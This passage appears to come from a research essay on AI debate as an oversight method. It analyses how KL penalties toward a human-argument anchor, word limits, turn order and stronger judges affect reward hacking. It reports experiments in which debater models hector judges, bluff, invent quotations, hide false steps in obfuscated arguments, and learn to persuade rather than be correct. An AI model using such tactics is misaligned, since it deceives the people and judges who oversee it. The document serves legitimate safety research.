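| 0.07 | 93% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 0.05% |

At the effective weight of about 0.07 that Arnesen and colleagues used, this critic would hector almost all the time. Choosing more courteous human debates for the anchor would help a great deal, since each hundredfold fall in the anchor's rate of hectoring adds another 4.6 nats to the penalty for hectoring. But designers can only select against exploits they already know about, and have to hope that the human debates contain few others.

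The KL penalty for long speeches is also small. Suppose the anchor has a 10 per cent chance of ending its speech after each sentence. A critic that always continues diverges from the anchor by ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, per sentence, so 40 extra sentences add 4.2 nats. At β = 0.05, this deducts 0.21 from the critic's reward. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit, the critic came to win on almost every problem, a gain that could easily outweigh such a deduction.

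A tight limit on drift may even favour crude exploits. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and related methods and found that smaller models, and models with less room to drift, relied more on simple features such as length. Their models had no opponent, so this is only indirect evidence about debate.

Crude exploits also carry over easily from one question to another. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their data, the gap between training and held-out reward grew much more for a proposer rewarded for correct answers than for one rewarded by the judge. They conclude that learning to persuade the judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics. This may be because a judge makes the same mistakes on many questions, so a tactic like hectoring gets rewarded in every debate, while the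 mathematics and the refutations needed differ from question to question.

### Obfuscated arguments and natural falsehoods

Even a debater that stays close to human argument can defeat the judge, because people already make some arguments that judges cannot assess. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described one kind, which they called obfuscated arguments, that they had seen in debate experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong, so that nobody can find the wrong step. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to say where the argument fails.

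If one step in a 100-step argument is false and the honest debater can only guess which, the debater has a 1 per cent chance of challenging it. In the other 99 per cent of debates, the judge examines a sound step and finds nothing wrong. The judge can't reject every long argument that nobody can fault, because many true conclusions also need long arguments. A judge that made no mistakes about individual steps would have the same problem, so this isn't judge hacking in the usual sense.

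The KL penalty offers little protection against obfuscated arguments, which hide a false step in a long chain. Each step reads like an ordinary sentence, and people may normally argue in long chains on technical questions. If a fifth of human arguments on some question have this form, a debater that always uses it need diverge from human argument by only 1.6 nats. The penalty could also hinder the honest debater if exposing the false step requires more careful analysis than people usually produce. Newer protocols such as prover-estimator debate try to deal with obfuscated arguments by changing the rules of the debate rather than by keeping debaters close to human argument.

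Simple falsehoods can be just as human-like. If 60 per cent of people give the same wrong explanation and 5 per cent give the right one, a debater drifts by 0.5 nats if it always gives the wrong explanation and by 3 nats if it always gives the right one. Judges may share the mistake. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues in which people and preference models sometimes preferred a convincing answer to a correct one. Zhou trained small Qwen3 models on school mathematics, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward and leaving little room for reasoning. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while only about 20 per cent were correct. The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average and contained bad arithmetic in a tidy layout instead of obvious tricks. A model of ordinary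 human work might well rate such answers as typical.

### A penalty or an early stop

A designer could also limit drift by training without a penalty and stopping early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared early stopping with a penalty in ordinary preference training. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained against a weaker proxy. As the model drifted, its gold score rose and then fell.

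Changing the penalty weight did not change this curve. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, which stopping training early could also have done. Since the penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, Gao and colleagues set it to zero in their other reinforcement-learning experiments. They warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to training settings. In an online discussion of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, one of them repeated the warning and said they were less confident in this finding than in others.

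The rise and fall has held up better than the comparison. Rafailov and colleagues found that the same kind of curve fitted models trained with DPO and its relatives. If d is the square root of the drift in nats, the curve is

R(d) = d ( a − b ln d )

where R is the improvement over the starting model and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at ln d = a/b − 1, while the improvement disappears entirely at ln d = a/b. The drift at which all the benefit has gone is therefore e², or about 7.4, times the drift at the peak. If the peak is at 5 nats, the model is back where it started at 37. The exact factor is uncertain, because a quadratic in d fitted nearly as well and would make it 4. DPO has a KL penalty built into its derivation, so these results also show that a penalty doesn't prevent overoptimisation when its weight is too low.

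*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still calls the 2022 study its closest empirical predecessor. Later experiments do not settle whether a penalty works better than stopping training early. Ackermann and colleagues found that a model trained with a penalty against a hackable judge ended up performing far better than one trained without. This shows that a penalty helps in a long run, but the unpenalised model might have done well if they had stopped training it in time.

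Debate adds a complication because its two players learn at different speeds. Kenton and colleagues tested proposers and critics from different points in training against one another. The critic improved for roughly the first 25 per cent of training, and the proposer for about 40 per cent. Stopping training when the critic has drifted far enough may therefore cut short the proposer's learning. A separate penalty weight for each role could let each player settle at its own level of drift. The 2022 experiment could not test this possible advantage of a penalty because it had only one player.

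In either case, designers need questions with known answers to choose the stopping point or penalty weight. They then have to assume that the choice also suits questions whose answers they don't know.

### Word limits, better judges and turn order

Word limits have the most direct support, since Kenton and colleagues' critic needed them. Limits from 50 to 150 words gave similar peak accuracy, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. So loosening the limit to let the critic explain subtle errors also gives it more room to bluff.

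Limiting length may also work only while length is the easiest thing to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the training objective, but it did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. This doesn't contradict the result from Kenton and colleagues, because they restricted an opponent whose speeches users never see, instead of correcting a single model's objective.

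A better judge slows hacking. Wells and colleagues saw this when they used the Qwen model as the judge, and Kenton and colleagues saw the reverse when they weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its evaluations to under fifty words. The critic then routinely invented quotations and claimed that the proposer had misread the question. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate improved on an unopposed adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. An earlier version of the paper recommends checking whether the judge responds to a critique by verifying the answer or just believes the critic.

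Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. In Zhou's experiment, wrong answers that fooled the model's own judgement also fooled judges from other companies. After the model was trained, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 57 per cent of the wrong answers, up from 48 per cent, and Gemma-3-12B accepted 92 per cent, up from 76. A panel that accepted an answer only if three judges from different model families all accepted it still let through 55 per cent of wrong answers.

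Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it had to assess cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72 per cent to 1 per cent. A prompt that only told the judge to recompute the answer had left that share at 72 per cent. However, this remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem, and debate is meant for problems the judge can't solve. On those, its own answer will be wrong and it will reject correct solutions too.

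Turn order also matters. When Kenton and colleagues gave the proposer a rebuttal after the critique, the weakened judge's verdicts stayed more accurate for longer, and the proposer nearly matched the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, preliminary runs showed no benefit from a rebuttal. Wells and colleagues' long protocol also included a rebuttal but gave the final turn to the critic, which used it to denounce solutions it had just accepted. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the final turn, but Wells and colleagues think it caused part of their problem. They suggest having both sides make their final statements at the same time and heavily penalizing the critic when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious.

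The proposer's rebuttals were full of bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. A rebuttal may therefore work partly by putting pressure on the judge to offset the critic's pressure. The verdict could then be accurate even though the debate is no easier to assess.

Designers could also leave the critic untrained, which is like giving it an infinite penalty weight with the untrained model as the anchor. The evidence on whether an untrained critic helps is mixed. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) approximated training by sampling several speeches and keeping the best. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic through self-play added little. In Kenton and colleagues' own preliminary runs, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, so they consider it essential to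 train the critic together with the model it critiques. If they're right, a very strong penalty on the critic would remove much of the benefit of debate.

### Whether debate can do without a constraint

Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than constrained optimisation to keep preventing reward hacking as models become more capable, because the critic is as capable as the proposer. The judge's help therefore improves along with the model the judge oversees. A fixed limit on drift doesn't improve in this way, and it protects less if a new model can find a better exploit within the same number of nats.

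Kenton and colleagues' result depended on a word limit. Without it, the critic misled the judge, and a more capable critic would presumably be better at doing so. They acknowledge this and describe less restrictive ways of balancing the game as essential future work. Their results support using debate together with a constraint, and give little reason to choose one over the other.

Because users see only the proposer's first answer, designers can restrict the critic more heavily. Unlike a word limit, a KL penalty would let the critic write a long explanation when a person would. But it would be weaker against exploits that incur little KL penalty, such as hectoring. A sensible first test would therefore combine a generous word limit with a KL penalty on the critic, and compare this with each measure alone.

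### What to monitor during training

Designers can include questions with known answers among the training questions and keep those answers out of the reward. If 300 correct solutions go through debate and the judge rejects 10 per cent of them, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, so a rise to 20 per cent would be easy to detect. A critic that browbeats the judge will probably do so on these questions too, because crude exploits work on many questions. An obfuscated argument is harder to catch, because it may appear only on questions too difficult to have known answers.

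A second judge that plays no part in training can show whether debaters are learning the quirks of one model, and Arnesen and colleagues used one for this purpose. Zhou's results mean that agreement between judges is weak evidence on its own, so the second judge should preferably be a person, or a model that solves the question first. Tests with people would also help show how far results from model judges apply to human judges. Zhou cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead people. However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examined one setting, which used simulated feedback, and reports that reward hacking disappeared there under more realistic conditions.

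Drift should be measured from the original human anchor and recorded separately for the proposer and the critic. It also helps to record where in a speech the drift occurs. Switching to a style that adds little total drift produces a jump in the opening words and little afterwards, while new content tends to spread drift over the whole speech. Low drift alone does not prove safety. The interpretations in the table follow from the experiments and calculations above, but no published debate run has tested them together.

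| Measure | Pattern | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreement with known answers | Falls while the proposer's reward rises | The proposer is hacking the judge |
| Judge agreement with known answers | Stays stable while the proposer's accuracy rises | The judge can still tell right from wrong on these questions |
| Rejection of correct answers | Rises along with the critic's reward | The critic is bluffing, so restrict it or change who speaks last |
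| Rejection of correct answers | Falls, while acceptance of wrong answers rises | The proposer is overpowering the critic |
| Transfer to a second judge | Win rates rise only with the training judge | The debaters have learned that judge's quirks |
| Transfer to a second judge | Win rates rise with both judges, but agreement with known answers falls | The judges share a weakness, so a larger panel may not help |
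| Drift by role | The critic's drift jumps in its opening words | It has probably adopted a cheap style, such as hectoring |
| Drift by role | Both roles stay close to the anchor, but agreement with known answers falls | The errors look human, so a heavier penalty is unlikely to help |

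## What the anchor costs in capability

A KL penalty heavy enough to keep exploits rare also keeps good arguments rare if people seldom make them. Designers can estimate the loss for a given argument from the penalty weight and how often the anchor policy produces that argument.

### The price of an unfamiliar argument

A debater that always makes an argument to which the anchor gives probability p drifts by ln(1/p) nats, so the argument's price in reward is

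β ln(1/p)

A win is again worth 1.

| How often the anchor makes the argument | Drift in nats | Price at β = 0.05 | Price at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 1.04 | 0.21 |

The KL penalty grows slowly as an argument becomes less likely under the anchor model, with each thousandfold drop in probability adding 6.9 nats. But at β = 0.05, the penalty for a one-in-a-billion argument exceeds the reward for a certain win. In the run by Arnesen and colleagues, where the effective weight was about 0.07, the penalty for a one-in-a-million argument is 0.99, almost the whole value of a win.

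As in the four-argument example, the best strategy uses a rare argument most of the time only if the argument's advantage in win rate exceeds roughly the KL penalty for using it. Suppose ordinary arguments win 40 per cent of debates on some question and a one-in-a-million argument would win 90 per cent. At β = 0.05, the advantage of 0.5 is less than the penalty of 0.69, and the best strategy uses the argument in only 2 per cent of speeches. At β = 0.01, it uses the argument in almost every speech.

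The probability p covers all speeches that make the same argument, however they are worded. If the anchor gives each token of a 100-token speech a probability of one half, then a debater that always recites that exact speech drifts by 69 nats. Even the most ordinary speech would seem unfamiliar by that measure. But if the debater varies its wording just as the anchor would, it gives each speech x in the class probability τ(x)/p, so every log ratio, and therefore the drift, equals ln(1/p). Favouring a fixed phrasing increases the drift beyond that.

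The right class contains every speech that would have the same effect on the judge. If an argument works only when its calculation is correct, versions with wrong calculations don't count towards p. Designers can't measure very small values of p by sampling, since they would need about three million speeches for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million argument at least once.

### How much a small drift can buy

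Arguments at the cheap end of the table can still be valuable. A simple way to study them is best-of-N selection, which draws N speeches from a reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. If no two speeches tie, the rank of the winner, as a fraction u between 0 and 1, has density N uᴺ⁻¹, while an ordinary speech has density 1. The drift is therefore the average of ln(N uᴺ⁻¹) over the winners. The average of ln u is −1/N, which gives the formula applied earlier to GPT-4 Turbo's selected speeches:

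drift = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The formula gives 1.4 nats for N = 10 and 2.0 for N = 20. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound, though researchers had often treated it as exact. It is nearly exact when each possible speech is very improbable. If a model has two equally likely outputs, selection cannot move it more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected speech outscores an ordinary one at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 91 per cent for N = 10.

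The size of the penalty also depends on the direction of the divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in a different way and gives N − 1 − ln N for the reversed divergence, which is 6.7 nats for N = 10. For the same selection, a penalty on KL(anchor ‖ debater) would therefore be almost five times as large as one on KL(debater ‖ anchor).

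Gould, Martin and colleagues applied best-of-N selection to debate in an experiment for Arcadia Alignment, a research group. For each question, they sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, at a cost of about $500. A judge model estimated the proposer's chance of winning each debate. The researchers could then calculate how accurate the proposer would be if the proposer, the critic or both chose the best of several samples.

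The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, with two other debaters and two other judges as checks. The 28 questions were ten programming problems from LiveCodeBench, plus formal proofs from miniF2F-Lean and grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1.

Arcadia Alignment reports accuracy gains of 20 to 40 per cent from choosing the best of ten, though not in every setting. Without a critic, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles. On the programming problems, it lowered accuracy while the judge's approval rose, but adding a critic removed that effect. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on the proofs. Giving the proposer as many extra tokens as a debate uses worked less well than debate on the programming problems and puzzles, but better on the proofs.

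At β = 0.05, the KL penalty for choosing the best of ten is at most 0.07. If the anchor were as capable as Claude Sonnet 4.6, quite a strong penalty would therefore still allow gains of this size.

The choice of questions helped keep the drift small. The team picked questions that the debater solved in more than 5 per cent and at most 60 per cent of eight attempts. To solve a question every time, a proposer that starts at 60 per cent needs to drift only 0.5 nats, and one that starts at 5 per cent needs to drift 3.0. A further 30 questions, chosen at random from those the model solved sometimes but not always, gave broadly similar results. A model of human argument might solve a much harder question once in a thousand attempts, so ten samples from it would contain a right answer only 1 per cent of the time.

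Choosing the strongest critiques barely changed average accuracy, though the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. Selection helped on five of the programming problems because the chosen critiques contained numerical counterexamples. It reduced accuracy on another problem, where even the chosen critiques had no working counterexample.

A convincing counterexample need not be correct in detail. One faulty program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point on a tree. A critique correctly judged the program wrong, using the case of a centre with two neighbours, for which the formula gives 6. The critique put the true value at 4, but it is 5, because the walker takes one step out, one step back and on average three more to reach the other neighbour. The critique still cut the proposer's estimated chance of winning to zero.

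### When the best arguments are not human

On the hard questions that debate is meant for, the decisive argument may be one that people almost never make. If so, the anchor suppresses the argument the judge needs. A critic limited to human arguments may also be too weak to challenge a proposer whose answers go beyond them.

Results from Go give this objection some support. In 2017, DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero entirely through self-play, starting from random moves. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared it with a network of the same design trained to predict human experts' moves. That network predicted the experts' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

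A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and reached an Elo rating of 5,185. AlphaGo Master, which used much the same algorithm along with human data and hand-designed features, was rated 4,858 and lost to it by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and eventually preferred variations that were new to professionals. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credit its strength to freedom from "the limits of human knowledge". The match can't isolate the effect of human data, because Master also used hand-designed features.

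By contrast, a human anchor raised AlphaStar's performance. Human examples may therefore help when search is difficult, as in StarCraft II, but limit a program once it can search well by itself.

In both games, however, the rules determine who won, so a strange move that wins is a good move. This isn't always true in debate, where a strange argument may win because it contains a real insight or because it exploits the judge.

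Human judges make many mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, and the judges chose between the two statements. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it, so they still picked the false statement about 42 per cent of the time.

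The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, so this error rate is probably higher than usual. The debaters also weren't trained to win debates. Still, if verdicts like these set the reward, a debater could gain a lot by reinforcing judges' false beliefs. AlphaGo Zero is evidence that human data can limit skill, but it gives no reason to expect that a debater without an anchor would use its extra skill honestly.

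### Human-sized steps

A debater may be able to make a superhuman case using only statements a human could make. Suppose a critic has to find the bug in a program of 10,000 lines. It might say, "Line 4,217 reads one item past the end of the list." Any programmer could make that remark and any judge with some training could check it, but people can't find the right line in a few seconds. Debate relies on this difference, because the debaters choose which steps to take and short statements let the judge check each one.

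AlphaGo Zero also shows how much careful selection can add. Its network gives each move a probability, and a search guided by those probabilities looks ahead to choose among the moves. The program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with the search, but only 3,055 when it skipped the search and always played the network's most probable move.

If skilled debate works this way, an anchor could keep every statement familiar and still permit superhuman performance. This is the best answer to the objection, but a KL penalty also applies to the choice of what to say, because the anchor assigns a probability to each choice as well as to each style of speech. If the anchor would name the faulty line once in 10,000 attempts, a critic that always names that line diverges from the anchor by 9.2 nats. The resulting penalty is 0.46 at β = 0.05 and 0.09 at β = 0.01.

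Drift also adds up across turns. A debater that makes a one-in-a-hundred choice on each of ten turns drifts by 10 × ln(100), or 46 nats, although none of its statements is very unusual. The penalty is 0.46 at β = 0.01 and 2.3 at β = 0.05, more than twice the value of a certain win.

The next table assumes that skilled choices raise a debater's chance of winning from 50 to 100 per cent. It gives the rarest choice that the debater could make on every turn without losing more in penalties than it gains.

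| Debater's turns | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 22,000 | no practical limit |
| 3 | 1 in 28 | 1 in 17 million |
| 10 | 1 in 2.7 | 1 in 148 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.6 | 1 in 12 |

The KL penalty restricts debaters most in long debates, which in theory give debate most of its power. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to say which half of the range contains Alice's error. An anchor that can't count the primes can only guess, so each correct choice adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence. Twenty correct choices add 13.9 nats, about as much as a single argument that the anchor would make one time in a million.

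Alice may incur only a small KL penalty for lying, because any plausible false count will do and she can choose one the anchor is likely to produce. If she is honest, she has to give exact counts, which the anchor would seldom produce. The penalty therefore discourages accuracy on questions the anchor usually gets wrong.

Designers could reduce the loss of capability by building the anchor from a more capable model. If a strong model still finds the faulty line in one attempt out of ten after fine-tuning on human debates, the critic drifts from the anchor by 2.3 nats instead of 9.2. Such an anchor would argue like a human but use the model's own knowledge. This would work only if fine-tuning taught the model how people argue without teaching it to miss the errors they miss, because a perfect imitation of people would miss those errors too.

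Designers could also exempt the first 5 nats of drift on each turn, which would allow a choice the reference model makes one time in a hundred without penalty. But the exemption would also cover hectoring, which adds only 4.6 nats in the earlier example.

### Leaving private reasoning free

Many current models reason in private before they write an answer. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, neither the judge nor the other player could see this reasoning. Hidden reasoning can't mislead the judge directly, so designers have less reason to keep it human-like and could apply the KL penalty only to the visible speech.

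Private reasoning seems to matter for critics. When Arcadia Alignment turned it off to save money, its critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust the critics.

The effect of exempting private reasoning from the penalty depends on whether the anchor has that reasoning in its context when it scores the speech. Suppose the critic's private reasoning identifies line 4,217 as faulty. With that reasoning in context, the anchor might assign a 90 per cent probability to naming the same line, so naming it adds only 0.1 nats to the critic's drift. The critic can then do the difficult search in unpenalised text and select flaws with superhuman skill while incurring almost no penalty.

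Letting the anchor see the critic's reasoning also lowers the penalty for bad behaviour. If the critic privately plans to attack the answer in capital letters, and the anchor would follow such a plan half the time, the penalty for hectoring is 0.7 nats instead of 4.6. If the anchor can't see the reasoning, the full penalty applies to both reporting the bug and hectoring.

The calculation is also less exact when the reasoning stays hidden from the anchor. Training code usually knows the probability of a speech only after a particular piece of reasoning. Comparing that with the anchor's probability gives, on average,

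KL(visible speech ‖ anchor) + I(reasoning; speech)

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much the speech depends on the reasoning. The estimate therefore overstates the drift that the judge could see, and overstates it most for debaters whose speeches follow closely from their reasoning.

A compromise would be to show the anchor only the facts that the private reasoning produced, such as line numbers, calculations and quotations, and not any plans about tone. This is conjecture, and a debater might learn to hide instructions among the facts. Human debate transcripts also contain no private reasoning, so an anchor trained on them could respond to it unpredictably.

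Even a constraint that applies only to visible text can reduce ability. Kenton and colleagues required a proposer with no critic to write its solution in numbered steps, each with a length limit, so that the judge could check them more easily. Accuracy peaked lower than without the format and later fell faster. They suspect the format took up capacity the model needed for mathematics.

### Anchoring only the critic

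Designers could penalise only the critic for drifting from human argument and leave the proposer's answer unconstrained, as Kenton and colleagues did with their word limits. The proposer could then solve problems by methods that people would never use.

But a free proposer needs a capable critic, because little else stops it from exploiting the judge. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. On questions beyond human ability, a critic that reasons as people do may not meet that standard, and its arguments would then not help the judge, even though they would be easy to read.

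The evidence on how much freedom the critic needs is mixed. In the Arcadia Alignment experiment, an unoptimised critic was good enough while the proposer chose from at most 20 samples, a drift of no more than 2 nats. Kenton and colleagues, who trained their proposer for much longer, found that a frozen critic did no better than having no critic. Both results would make sense if an unoptimised critic can handle a proposer that has changed a little but not one that has had time to learn its weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that optimising the critic may start to help only once the proposer exploits the unoptimised one.

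If this is right, a tight limit on the critic sacrifices little capability early in training and more later. Designers could start with a heavy penalty on the critic and reduce it when the proposer begins to win with wrong answers, which they could detect using questions with known answers. They would also have to check that the critic didn't start to bluff under the lighter penalty.

One model can play both roles and still have a penalty on its critiques alone, because the training code tracks which role produced each speech. But Kenton and colleagues warn that the roles may interfere with each other's learning when they share weights. A penalty on the critic could therefore also hold back the proposer. Training two separate models would avoid this interference but take twice the memory.

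## Whether the anchor brings training closer to the intended equilibrium

A penalty on the critic alone also changes where the proposer settles, because each player's best strategy depends on the other's. Training might approach any of three outcomes:

- The intended equilibrium is the goal of debate, with honest answers and substantive criticism.
- The judge's equilibrium is the stable outcome of the game that a particular judge's verdicts create, mistakes included.
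- The regularised equilibrium is the stable outcome once each player's KL penalty counts as part of its payoff.

If the judge is good enough, the equilibrium under that judge is the intended one, and a penalty can only move debaters away from it. If the judge has a weakness, training without a penalty pushes debaters towards exploiting it. A penalty may limit this, but it helps only if the anchor's style of argument is better than the one the judge rewards.

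### A game with two answers and two kinds of criticism

In this invented game, the proposer gives an honest or a false answer, and the critic either tries to refute it on the merits or abuses it. The table gives the chance that the judge accepts the answer.

| | Critic tries to refute | Critic abuses |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| False answer | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The proposer's reward is the chance of acceptance, and the critic's is 1 minus that chance. The proposer earns more by being honest, whatever the critic does. When the answer is honest, the critic earns 0.3 by trying to refute it and 0.4 by being abusive. The equilibrium under this judge is therefore an honest proposer with an abusive critic, while in the intended equilibrium the critic argues on the merits.

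Users would still get honest answers at the judge's equilibrium. But the abuse cuts the proposer's advantage for being honest to 0.1, down from 0.5, so a slightly worse judge could reward lying more than honesty.

Now add the KL penalties. Let h be the share of honest answers and a the share of abusive critiques, with h₀ and a₀ for the same shares under the anchor. The formula for the optimum gives one equation for each player:

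h / (1 − h) = h₀ / (1 − h₀) × exp( (0.5 − 0.4a) / β₁ )

a / (1 − a) = a₀ / (1 − a₀) × exp( (0.4h − 0.3) / β₂ )

β₁ is the proposer's penalty weight and β₂ is the critic's. The bracketed terms are the advantages of honesty over falsehood and of abuse over refutation. The regularised equilibrium is the pair of values that satisfies both equations.

The next table assumes that the anchor is abusive in 1 per cent of critiques. The last column gives the exploitability, which is the total extra reward the players could get from the judge, ignoring penalties, if each switched to a best reply to the other's current strategy.

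| Honesty under the anchor | β₁ (proposer) | β₂ (critic) | Honest answers | Abusive critiques | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99% | 3% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.01 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | under 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 59% | 0.5% | 0.20 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 99% | 7% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | over 99.9% | 3% | 0.10 |

When the anchor is honest half the time, a penalty weight of 0.1 brings play close to the intended equilibrium, but a weight of 0.01 lets the critic become abusive.

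An anchor that is honest only 1 per cent of the time might represent a question that most people get wrong. With this anchor, a penalty weight of 0.1 keeps about two-fifths of the answers false, even though the judge would reward honesty. Abuse almost disappears because the critic has many false answers to refute, but this is not a success for the anchor, because the proposer would have been honest without any penalty.

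Separate weights solve this problem because a light penalty lets the proposer abandon the anchor's false beliefs, while a heavier one keeps the critic from becoming abusive. A shared weight of 0.05 does almost as well here, and any shared weight between about 0.02 and 0.11 keeps most answers honest and most critiques civil. But designers don't know the numbers in the table, and on other questions no shared weight may work.

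The example assumes that honest answers do better than false ones under this judge. Suppose instead that the judge's probability of accepting a false answer is 0.2 higher than for an honest one, whatever the critic does. If the anchor is honest half the time, the proposer gives honest answers 12 per cent of the time at β₁ = 0.1 and 40 per cent at β₁ = 0.5. A heavier penalty can bring this share closer to the anchor's 50 per cent but never above it. Designers need a better judge or a more honest anchor to get mostly honest answers on such questions.

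### A bound on exploitability

A simple argument limits how much a player could gain by leaving the regularised equilibrium. Let u be a player's average reward from the judge, π* its strategy at that equilibrium and b its best reply when penalties don't count. Because π* maximises the penalised payoff, b can't do better on that measure:

u(π*) − β KL(π* ‖ τ) ≥ u(b) − β KL(b ‖ τ)

Rearranging, and dropping a term that can't be negative, gives

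u(b) − u(π*) ≤ β KL(b ‖ τ)

The possible gain is therefore at most the penalty for the best reply. If the best reply always uses an argument that the anchor uses with probability p, this limit is β ln(1/p). The sum of the two players' limits is an upper bound on exploitability.

At β = 0.1, the critic's best reply in the first row of the table is constant abuse, so its gain can't exceed 0.1 × ln(100), or 0.46. Its actual gain is 0.09. The proposer's limit is also 0.46 when the anchor is honest 1 per cent of the time, and it could gain 0.20. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative once β ln(1/p) reaches 1, which at β = 0.1 happens if the anchor would produce the best reply less than once in 22,000 attempts.

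Jacob and colleagues prove a related result for the average strategies that their algorithm produces in two-player zero-sum games. Their limit depends on the probability of the rarest available action. Some speeches a language model could write have almost zero probability, so this limit is far too loose for debate. A more useful limit groups all speeches that make the same argument and uses the probability of the best reply instead.

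The bound limits the distance from the equilibrium under this judge, not from the intended equilibrium. In the table, exploitability is lowest in the row where 99.6 per cent of critiques are abusive. The intended pair of strategies has an exploitability of 0.1, because under this judge a critic that argues on the merits could gain that much by becoming abusive. Designers who minimise exploitability will therefore remove the protection the anchor was meant to provide.

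Game theorists usually treat this gap as a fault to correct. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, describe the bias that regularisation causes as unavoidable and study a method that doesn't use regularisation. They prove that its strategies approach the original game's equilibrium at an exponential rate if the game has an equilibrium that gives every action some probability. The two-by-two game has no such equilibrium, since its equilibrium uses only honesty and abuse. Even where the method works, it leads to the equilibrium of the preferences it is trained on, which is an advantage if the judge is reliable but a disadvantage if the judge rewards abuse.

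### Why the regularised equilibrium is unique

A finite two-player zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but it has exactly one if both players are under a KL penalty and the anchor gives every action some probability.

If both players choose once and at the same time, the penalised game has at most one equilibrium. Each player's penalty then depends only on its own strategy, so adding the other player's penalty to its payoff doesn't change its incentives, and it makes the game zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, pairing one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium. So if there were two equilibria, the proposer's strategies from both would be best replies to the same critic strategy. But the KL penalty is strictly convex, which means that a mixture of two different strategies has a smaller penalty than the average of their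 penalties. The mixture would do better against that critic than either strategy alone, so the proposer's two strategies must be the same. The same argument applies to the critic.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a closely related game has exactly one equilibrium. In that game, two models answer the same prompt and a preference model picks the better answer. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), an answer's log-probability at equilibrium is, up to a constant, its log-probability under the reference model plus a term proportional to its chance of beating the opponent's answer. The two equations for the debate game have the same form.

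Real debates take several turns. If the debaters alternate and each sees everything said so far, the equilibrium is still unique. The last speaker has one best mixture of speeches at every point in the debate, which determines the value of each option for the previous speaker, and so on back to the opening. This reasoning can fail when the debaters give several rounds of simultaneous speeches, as in the run by Arnesen and colleagues. One debater's first speech can then affect the other's later penalties, so the penalised payoffs no longer add up to a constant. Crediting each debater with its opponent's penalty would fix this. According to *NashDreamer* (2026), a game-playing method called R-NaD changes the reward in a way that keeps the game zero-sum.

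Because the equilibrium is unique, the starting model leaves no trace there, just as in the case of a single debater.

### Results on convergence

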